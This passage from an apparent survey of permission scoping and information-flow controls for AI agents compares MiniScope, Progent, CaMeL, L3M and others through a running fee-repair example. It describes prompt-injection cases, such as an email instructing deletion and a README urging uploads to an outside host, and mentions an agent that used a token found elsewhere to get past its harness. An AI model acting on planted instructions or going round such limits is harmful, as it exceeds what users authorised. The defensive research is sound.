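The researchers demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. In the booking, it stopped the agent from reading July's calendar when it had permission only for June, adding an event with read-only access, and reading a credit card without permission. The researchers provoked these refusals deliberately and report no error rates, so the demonstrations show that the checks work but not how often a policy would be wrong. In the Ajar tests, AC4A refused many required calls, but a model wrote those policies.

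Sharma and Grossman describe several ways for AC4A to fail:

- If a function understates what a call reads, AC4A enforces the wrong limit, because it can't check the function against the application.
- For web pages, AC4A relies on a file that links parts of the page to resources. A redesign can make the file out of date, and any part of the page that the file doesn't mention stays visible to the agent.
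- Permissions last until the user removes them. An agent that received write access to one date to change a meeting could later delete another meeting on that date.
- AC4A can't compare amounts, so a limit such as purchases under $200 needs its own entry in the tree.

### MiniScope's permission dialog

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes which permissions to request but leaves the decision to the user. It works with OAuth, a standard that lets an application use part of someone's account without their password. Each service defines its own OAuth permissions and publishes which API methods each one allows.

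MiniScope rebuilds a hierarchy from those lists. If *M*(*s*) is the set of methods that permission *s* allows, MiniScope places *s* below *t* when

*M*(*s*) ⊆ *M*(*t*).

The names of permissions don't always reflect this order. In Google Calendar, the permission to read events sounds broader than the one to read public events, but it allows fewer methods.

The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope translates its tool calls into API methods. For each permission *s*, it sets *x*ₛ to 1 if the agent should have the permission and 0 if not. It then minimises

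the sum of cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ over all permissions,

subject to every planned method having at least one chosen permission that allows it. The cost of a permission is based on the number of methods it allows. Choosing the narrowest permission for each method separately would not always give the cheapest set, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods have permissions on more than one branch of the hierarchy.

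If the plan needs new permissions, the user sees a phone-style dialog with four options: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and checks each call before forwarding it.

The solver finds permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user asked for. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to answer an email, which contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The misled agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly computes that the plan needs permission to delete. The attack fails only if the user notices the word "delete" in the permission dialog, and no dialog appears if the user has already granted that permission.

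The researchers tested MiniScope on about 2,600 requests that a model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. Each application had between 32 and 247 methods. Some requests needed one method, some needed several, and some combined three applications.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time compared with an agent that had no permission checks, or up to 7% according to the paper's introduction. These times exclude waiting for the user. The researchers also had models choose the permissions, given the plan and the service's permission lists. For requests across several applications, the agent took about 20 seconds in total with this method and about 5 seconds with MiniScope. Proprietary models chose the same permissions as MiniScope on 70–83% of requests, and open-source models did so on 20–34%.

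The researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate the burden on users. Simulated users had to answer a dialog for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A user who judged each request answered about a quarter as many dialogs as they would have with a separate permission for every method. The simulation doesn't show whether real people would read the dialogs.

### Predictions from the request and Progent's approval rule

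A model can draft the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted, as CapScope's prediction step does. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model revise the policy as the agent learns more, so planted text could influence the policy.

In Progent, the model may propose a new policy after each tool result, listing the permitted tools and arguments. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the new policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *P* already allows every call that *P′* allows, the update is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

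For the fee repair, the first policy might allow edits anywhere in `src/billing/`. Once the agent has found the fault, the model could limit edits to `fees.py`, and Progent would apply the change immediately. If the README then misled the model into adding the outside host to the policy, the solver would detect the expansion, and the upload would stay blocked unless someone approved it.

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of calls the agent can make can shrink without approval but can't grow. The property doesn't guarantee that the first policy is correct, and it depends on who approves expansions. Progent can refuse all expansions, send them to a person, or approve them all. Approving them all removes the protection.

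Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, which is encouraging, but a person still has to tell legitimate expansions of permissions from malicious ones. Both can begin with text in an email or a file, since a user may ask an agent to carry out a to-do list that somebody else sent.

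### Permissions from role and company policy

A company often knows things that a request leaves out, such as what each department does and which combinations of access it forbids. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that combines this knowledge with a prediction. The design comes from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). An agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

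- The role ceiling lists everything the user's department may use.
- A classifier reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. It must be more confident to grant a risky permission than a harmless one.
- Prohibitions break up dangerous pairs. For example, an agent that can read a database loses the ability to make web requests, unless the company's policy gives that department both.

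The agent has no contact with the classifier, but an attacker who can alter the task description could mislead the classifier. The agent could then get at most the permissions that the role ceiling and the prohibitions allow.

Noyan used 600 tasks that a model had written for a fictional company with six departments. The main classifier, a small language model called RoBERTa-large, trained on 500 of them, and the other 100 were for testing.

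| Classifier | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word statistics | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, and average precision should be at least 0.90. No classifier met both conditions at any setting. RoBERTa-large's rate of 21% is also uncertain because there were only 100 test tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 30%.

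The complete system removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted authority that agents would have with all 15 permissions, while the role ceiling alone removed 27.9%. Wrongful refusals raise these figures, because the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needs. The complete system left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed.

The prohibitions had no effect when applied after the main classifier, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. To test them as a backup, Noyan bypassed the classifier and applied them to each department's ceiling. They reduced the risk-weighted ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

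Data and Analytics lost the most. Its ceiling includes permission to read uploaded files, so a prohibition removed web requests from every task. Of the department's 90 tasks, 28 needed web requests, and none of those needed to read an uploaded file. Noyan suggests applying a prohibition only when an agent tries to use both permissions. That would have allowed 56 of the 57 blocked tasks across the three departments, but Noyan hasn't tested it on a running agent. The experiments included no attacks, so they can't show how easily a malicious task description would mislead the classifier.

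### Two ways to complete the fee repair

A task may have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which is the smallest. Noyan's dataset still labels each task with its minimum permissions, and MiniScope's solver returns one answer for each plan.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define what a task needs as a family of sets. Let *E* be all the effects that the permission system controls, *S* the current state and *q* the current step of the task. Req(*a*) is the set of effects that action *a* requests. Then

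Need(*S*, *q*) = {*X* ⊆ *E* : some plan completes *q* from *S*, and Req(*a*) ⊆ *X* for every action *a* in that plan}.

A set of permissions belongs to the family if the agent could finish the step with only those permissions. Adding permissions never makes a plan impossible, so if *X* belongs to the family, every set that contains *X* does too. A least member would be one that every other member contains.

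Suppose the developer's machine has a copy of the documentation in a folder outside the repository. The agent can then look up the fee in two ways. Let

- *C* = {read the repository, edit `fees.py`, run `pytest`},
- *n* = contact the documentation site,
- *r* = read the documentation folder.

Suppose also that every plan for the repair needs all of *C* and at least one of *n* and *r*. The sets *C* ∪ {*n*} and *C* ∪ {*r*} are both sufficient, but *C* alone is not.

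If the family had a least member *L*, both sufficient sets would contain it. *L* would then lie within their intersection:

*L* ⊆ (*C* ∪ {*n*}) ∩ (*C* ∪ {*r*}) = *C*.

Since *L* is sufficient and *C* contains it, *C* would have to be sufficient too. It isn't, so there is no least member. Both sets are minimal, because removing any permission from either one makes the repair impossible.

A minimal grant can therefore still cause a false denial. If the developer grants *C* ∪ {*n*} and the agent tries to read the local folder, the harness refuses a correct way to do the work. Granting both *n* and *r* avoids the refusal but leaves the agent with a permission it won't use. The better choice depends on facts outside the definition, such as whether the folder also holds private files.

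Letting the agent decide by stating its needs would be unsafe because, as Zhang and Zhang point out, an attacker who has influenced the agent will also have influenced those stated needs. They propose that the user set a ceiling that the agent cannot raise. Below it, the agent can give up permissions freely but needs specified evidence to gain any. They treat an exchange, such as replacing *r* with *n*, like an expansion. Progent's guarantee also requires this, because applying an exchange automatically would allow a new call without approval. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model and have not yet measured how it performs.

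### Microsoft's and Google's permission catalogues

There may be no smallest set even if the agent can do the work in only one way, because providers sell permissions in bundles. Suppose the agent only has to read and edit `fees.py`, and the available permissions are:

- read, write and delete files in `src/billing/`,
- read and write files anywhere in the repository.

Either set of permissions is enough. One would let the agent delete billing files, and the other would let it change files outside the billing folder, so neither set contains the other.

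In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) searched for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. The Microsoft table covers Graph, the company's interface to email, files, user directories and devices. Xu defined a task as a set of operations and compared grants by all the operations they allow. A grant that is sufficient for a task is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows a strictly smaller set of operations.

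| Catalogue | Tasks | Tasks with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, acting as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Xu built the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, without using records of real agents. The rates describe the catalogues, so they can't be used to predict how often an agent would meet the problem. An agent that mostly reads email could have a very different rate from one that manages devices.

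Xu sorted the pairs of competing grants by cause:

| Cause | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One grant reaches more operations, but the other can change more | 5–13% |
| Each grant reaches services that the other doesn't | 28–46% |
| The grants divide overlapping services differently | 41–67% |

The last group contains the pairs that the tests didn't place in either of the other two. In many of these pairs, one grant gives broad powers over a small area and the other gives limited powers over a much larger one, as in the billing folder example.

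Two minimal grants for the same task can allow very different numbers of operations. Managing Firebase projects on Google requires either a grant that allows 248 operations or one that allows 12,247. The larger grant must omit at least one operation that the smaller one allows, or it wouldn't be minimal, but that doesn't make the two equally risky.

### What a least-privilege solver can claim

An agent could read the details of a BigQuery database project with either of two minimal permissions. A program can choose among minimal grants like these by scoring each one, but the result depends on how it scores them.

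| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A solver that counts all operations, as MiniScope's does, would choose `bigquery`, while one that counts only operations that make changes would choose the other scope. Xu found that two reasonable measures of risk disagreed in this way for 28.7% of competing pairs on Google and for 16–23% in the two main Graph groups.

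MiniScope therefore selects the set of permissions that minimizes its cost function, which Zhu and colleagues allow developers to replace. Calling this set "the" least privilege for a task would hide the fact that it depends on the chosen cost function.

Adding up the number of methods each permission allows can also produce a grant that isn't minimal, because shared methods are counted more than once. Suppose two permissions allow three methods each and share two of them. Together they allow four methods, but the sum is 6. A broader permission that allows the same four and one more has a total of 5. If either option covers the plan, the solver picks the broader permission, although the pair allows strictly less.

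The same problem affects the comparison between MiniScope and language models. Zhu and colleagues counted a model's answer as overprivileged if it was sufficient but had a higher cost than MiniScope's. Some of those answers may have been minimal grants with a different kind of risk, so the models' error rates could be somewhat overstated.

Microsoft rates most Graph permissions from 1 to 4, but these ratings leave many choices unresolved because competing permissions often have the same rating. In the two main Graph groups, 67% and 74% of competing pairs tied. Ratings also tied for 61% of pairs in which one grant contained the other, so much of the difficulty is that four levels are too few. For listing and creating OAuth grants, a permission that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11 are both rated 4.

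Xu also asked six leading models to choose the grant with the least additional authority from lists that included unnecessarily broad ones. They chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as their choice on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. A test that checks only for minimality would miss this weakness. In another experiment, all the options were minimal. Telling the models how many operations each option allowed raised the share of narrowest choices from 54.6% to 79.9%, so permission names alone evidently gave them too little information.

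Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For the BigQuery task, the dialog could offer a choice between a grant that covers fewer services and one that allows fewer ways to change data. If real work resembles Xu's tasks, such a choice would arise in about one task in 30 on Google and almost a third of tasks on Graph. Users who already approve most prompts might not compare the options carefully. A company could avoid many of these prompts by deciding in advance which kind of risk matters more.

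### When the provider offers only coarse permissions

A provider can always remove a conflict between two minimal grants by adding a permission for only the operations that both allow. Each grant covers every operation the task needs, so the new permission would too, and it would be smaller than either grant. In the billing example, it would allow reading and writing in `src/billing/`.

This is easiest when the grants cover the same area at different levels of detail. When they cover different services, the new permission might have to combine parts of several products, which is less natural for a provider to offer. Google's catalogue has finer permissions within each service than Microsoft's, and Xu considers this consistent with Google's lower rate of conflicts.

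A catalogue can also have no conflicts because it is too coarse. If a provider offers only one permission, which allows everything, every task has a single smallest grant, but that grant also allows every action the task doesn't need. At PocketOS, the token for managing domain names could also delete production volumes. If Railway had no narrower token, a solver would have correctly returned that one as the least authority available.

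However accurate its predictions, a classifier can't separate two kinds of access that share one permission. In Noyan's test, one permission, `database_read`, accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. It covers both harmless and sensitive data, so a classifier has to grant access to both or neither. Noyan recommends splitting the permission by sensitivity before improving the classifier.

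Application developers sometimes ignore finer permissions that already exist. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete emails, although it was advertised only for reading them.

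If a provider offers no finer permissions, the harness can add the missing limit. It can keep the broad token away from the agent and check every call against a narrower rule before forwarding it, much as MiniScope does with the user's credentials. An agent that only needs to manage domain names then couldn't delete a volume through the harness. The provider would still accept the deletion from anyone who had the token, so this fails if the agent finds a copy elsewhere, as PocketOS's agent did.

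## What harm remains possible inside a correctly scoped grant?

Suppose the developer has chosen good scopes for the fee repair. The agent may read the repository, edit only `src/billing/fees.py`, run `pytest` in a sandbox with no network access, and fetch pages from the documentation site. This grant covers every call the repair needs and leaves out the README's host. The agent can still write the wrong fee, run harmful code from the project, or include private code in a request to the documentation site.

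### A permitted edit with the wrong content

A Write capability for `fees.py` lets the agent write any text to that file, including a fee of zero. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge this limit in L3M. Their theorems describe what a tool call can do but don't show that a patch is correct. L3M would also make such an edit without review, and could undo it only if somebody noticed the mistake.

The sandbox around `pytest` doesn't contain this harm either. Once the company deploys the library, `fees.py` runs with access to real customer accounts, which the agent never had. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, permission to edit one file gives the agent authority over whatever that file later does.

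Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues that patches, file contents and shell commands need their own authorisation, because they can change behaviour even when they look like data. His system, CXI, checks three things before an action runs:

- A trusted source must authorise each sensitive field, such as the path.
- The policy must authorise the exact effect of the content.
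- The action itself must have permission to happen now, which also covers retries and repeated calls.

CXI ties all three to one record of the action, so the agent can't reuse an approval for something else. For example, the agent may use a file name from a test log to fill in the path, but it can't use the log as approval for the edit.

In 400 coding runs, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that escaped these checks, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. The other 169 runs may include false denials, but the model can also produce a malformed proposal or a poor patch. CXI still depends on a validator to determine which effects are acceptable, and for the fee repair, that validator would need a way to check that the fee is right.

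### Permission to act and authority for this request

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating, which determines the tools an agent can use, from authorising an individual call, which depends on the values in the call, the user and the session. An agent's permission to change payout accounts, for instance, doesn't show that the merchant asked for a particular change.

The agent's decision to make a call is also weak evidence that the call is authorised. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests with planted instructions, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models. The tests used one researcher's set of cases, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

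Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, limits payments and compares account names and other restricted values with lists written by the operator. It can also guard against repeated calls by requiring a trusted key that identifies the request. Operators must not use any model's output to build the lists, because text that misled the model could then change them. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacker that adapted to its refusals. It refused none of ten harmless calls, but with so small a sample, its false-denial rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

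Much of this check is a finer scope, since CapScope's predicates also examine arguments. A list of approved accounts works when the operator knows the right values in advance, but it can't show that the user wants to pay one of those accounts today. The grants in *ToolFence* (2026) also authorise a class of future calls, so its monitor still checks each call against the stage of the work, the required evidence and the remaining budget.

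Approval can also cover one exact request. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, write the action, caller, session, inputs and context in a fixed format, ρ, and compute

*h* = HMAC(key, ρ).

The policy engine approves *h*, and a separate executor recomputes it before acting. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, *h* changes and the executor refuses. This guarantees that only the approved request runs, but Ma and Schmid don't claim that every approved action matches what the user meant. The executor can also refuse correct work. If SecureClaw's rule covered file edits, an agent that corrected a typo in its patch after approval would invalidate the approval.

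### What a permitted build or test runs

Permission to compile a program often lets an agent run code from the project. Eisenach and colleagues note that build recipes and compiler plugins execute during the build, so their design for builds separates network access from access to private source code.

| Stage | What it can read | Network | Where results go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Public lists of dependencies | Yes | A package cache |
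| Build | The source code, without changing it | No | The finished program |
| Run | The finished program, without changing it | No | A new output folder |

One agent fetches and builds, and another runs the result. If a planted instruction misleads the builder, its code still runs inside the build sandbox, but the finished program doesn't run until someone hands it to the second agent.

A sandbox limits what code can change or send, but it can't make the code's output reliable. The tests import `fees.py`, so a faulty or hostile version of that file could affect their results. A passing result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the agent could edit the tests.

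This design also causes false denials. If the build needs a package that the fetch stage missed, L3M treats this as an error in the plan and doesn't reconnect to the network, so the build fails even if the developer would have let the agent install the package.

### A permitted read followed by a permitted send

The documentation site has a search page, and each search sends text to the site. The agent needs to read the private billing code and may need to search for a function's name. Together, these permissions also let it send the private code to the site in a search.

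Finer permissions do not necessarily stop an agent from leaking private data. If a policy judges every call separately, it allows any sequence of calls that are each allowed individually. Suppose the developer replaces read access to the whole repository with a separate permission for each file. If a repair requires one private file and one search, the agent still needs both permissions, and it could put the file's contents in the search query. Finer scopes prevent the leak only if they remove access to the private data or to every place the agent could send it. Otherwise, the policy must consider what the agent has already read when deciding whether to allow the search.

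Personal data can leak even without an attacker. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes models that include more personal data in a call than the tool needs. The tool's operator can keep the excess, even if the tool works correctly. Someone who combines data from several calls may also learn things about a user that no single call reveals.

A policy can forbid the combination outright, but Noyan's prohibitions, which do this, also blocked legitimate tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also restricts combinations, and its tests required separate settings for each kind of work. A more selective rule would allow the search unless private data had influenced it.

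### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them where the data could do harm. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, distinguish two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive data is, so that secrets don't reach people without permission to see them. Integrity labels record how trustworthy data is, so that text from a stranger doesn't control an important action.

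When a program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. In the notation of Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, *S* means secret and *U* means untrusted:

| Data in the fee repair | Labels |
|---|---|
| The developer's request | None |
| Private billing code | {*S*} |
| The documentation page | {*U*} |
| A search written after reading the billing code | {*S*} |
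| A patch based on the code and the page | {*S*, *U*} |

A network rule could refuse anything labelled *S*, and an edit rule could refuse anything labelled *U*. The network rule would stop the agent from putting the billing code in a search. But once the agent has read that code, the rule would also block a harmless search for the name of a standard Python function, because the harness can't tell which parts of the context influenced the model.

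Labels also have to track information revealed by a program's decisions. If a program sends a message only when an account balance exceeds a limit, the message reveals something about the balance even if it doesn't contain the number. Garby and colleagues show that such influence is easy to miss, particularly when it comes from a branch of the program that didn't run. They proved in Lean that their language tracks these influences, but the proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

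### Label creep

Over a long task, labels tend to spread until most of the agent's work carries them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, study this "label creep" in a simulation. Their measure of lost usefulness is

*L* = (calls that introduce or run with a sensitive label) / (all calls).

Suppose a single agent fetches the documentation, reads the private code, edits `fees.py` and runs the tests. If it fetches the documentation first, three of the four calls are sensitive, so *L* = 0.75. If it reads the code first, all four are sensitive and the network rule blocks the fetch.

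The simulation compared ways of connecting several agents, using randomly generated tasks that had 20 calls each in most experiments. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, passing all messages through an orchestrator raised *L* by about five percentage points over an ideal arrangement. Letting every agent contact every other matched the ideal, because information didn't pass through agents that had no use for it. Using more agents also reduced *L*, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. However, the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

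No arrangement eliminated the problem. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label when the data is safe to release. They didn't run real agents, and a sensitive call isn't necessarily refused, so *L* measures exposure to false denials rather than their rate.

SecureClaw limits what enters the agent's context. A gateway keeps the sensitive data and gives the agent a reference and a short summary. The summary has at most eight fields or items per container, with long text cut at 512 characters. On a benchmark of leaks through agents' answers and internal messages, the share of cases with a leak fell from 93.95% to 3.23%, but success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. A reference would work well for an access token that the agent only has to pass on, but the agent couldn't repair `fees.py` from a summary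 of it.

### CaMeL's two models

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that Debenedetti and colleagues designed it in 2025 by combining labels on data with Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models.

In CaMeL, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task, without seeing any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from a web page or an email, a second model with no tools reads the text and returns a value. CaMeL labels each value with its source and permitted recipients, then checks those labels before each tool call. It calls the labels "capabilities", although they describe data and don't give an agent the right to act.

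For the fee repair, the program might fetch the documentation page, use the second model to extract the fee, and write it into `fees.py`. An instruction planted on the page couldn't add a step that uploads a file, but the page could still give the wrong fee, which the program would put in the library unless a policy required a more trusted source.

That policy might also refuse the right fee. Girrens and Wang measured this problem in SPA, which also fixes its plan before calling any tools. Turning on its information-flow checks reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks use outside information to decide what to do. With the checks on, the attack they tested never succeeded on AgentDojo and succeeded 0.2% of the time on an extended version in which later requests reuse earlier results. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's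 policy checks halve its task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *APPA* (2026), which aims to make information-flow control "recoverable", reports 64.2–91% utility and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, but on different tests.

Planning everything in advance is also difficult when the agent has to investigate first. The planning model can't know which function contains the billing fault before anyone reads the code. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on a competing system, tested CaMeL and found that it blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of the ordinary work. It completed none of the work for three agents that handled GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks, because the planner couldn't turn those tasks into complete programs.

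CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent delegates to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which a parent agent includes untrusted text in its instructions to a child, whose planner then treats the text as a trusted request. They fix this by sending instructions and data separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The last two rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so the constructed example is better evidence of the vulnerability than the benchmark is.

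### L3M's two information limits

Eisenach and colleagues suggest dividing work so that little information can pass between agents, whatever those agents try to do. For example, a private agent could read the billing code but have no network access, while a researcher agent could use the network but not read the code. The private agent would send questions to the researcher by internal mail.

Let *S* be the private code, *M* everything the private agent sends to the researcher, *E* everything the researcher sends outside, and *Z* the information that is already public. If *M* has a fixed total length of *k* bytes, then

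I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ I(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ H(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) is the amount *E* reveals about *S* to someone who already knows *Z*. It can't exceed what *M* reveals about *S*, because the researcher learns about the code only through *M*. *M* can't reveal more than H(*M* | *Z*), which is how uncertain *M* is to someone who knows *Z*. The final limit follows because each byte holds eight bits.

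If *k* = 100, the researcher can leak at most 800 bits in one message, however many pages it visits. That is far too little to copy a large repository, but enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Twenty messages would raise the total limit to 16,000 bits.

The limit also requires that *M* include every route between the agents. A message's length can carry information if it varies, and so can the timing of messages or a shared file. L3M's permissions can separate the agents, but L3M doesn't yet enforce these conditions or a limit on the total.

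The second arrangement limits how much an untrusted page can influence an agent. A temporary reader with no tools or files answers a question about the page with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The harness treats any other answer, failure or timeout as "unclear". Three possible answers carry at most

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per call,

provided that the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more. Ten calls allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of answers, or about 15.8 bits. The agent must also avoid reading the page itself.

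Answers within these limits can still be wrong. If the agent asks whether the page gives a fee of 2%, one false "yes" could put the wrong fee in the library. The agent also can't get an unknown fee from a single three-word menu. Allowing any amount from 0.00 to 99.99 would solve this, but it would raise the limit to log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and let a hostile page supply any of 9,999 wrong amounts.

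### What each control adds and refuses

| Control | Harm it can prevent | Correct work it may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around `pytest` | Uploads and outside file changes by the code under test | Tests that need a missing package or an outside folder |
| Information-flow rules | Private code in a search, or an untrusted value in an edit | A harmless search after reading private code, or a correct fee from the documentation |
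| Review | A wrong fee or another unwanted use of a permission | A correct change that the reviewer misunderstands |

Reviewers can check what an edit means, which the other two controls can't do. A developer who knows the fee can spot a wrong number in the patch. A second model may have less information, because the agent's explanation can omit where a value came from or what private data a request contains. Review can also block harmless work when no reviewer is available. L3M treats a call as unsafe when it can't reach the reviewer, and by default it rejects unresolved calls when no person is present.

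For the fee repair, the developer could avoid some refusals by having the agent fetch the documentation before it reads the private code, so that the request carries no secret label. The fee on the page would still be untrusted, so a strict integrity rule would hold the edit until the developer confirmed the number.
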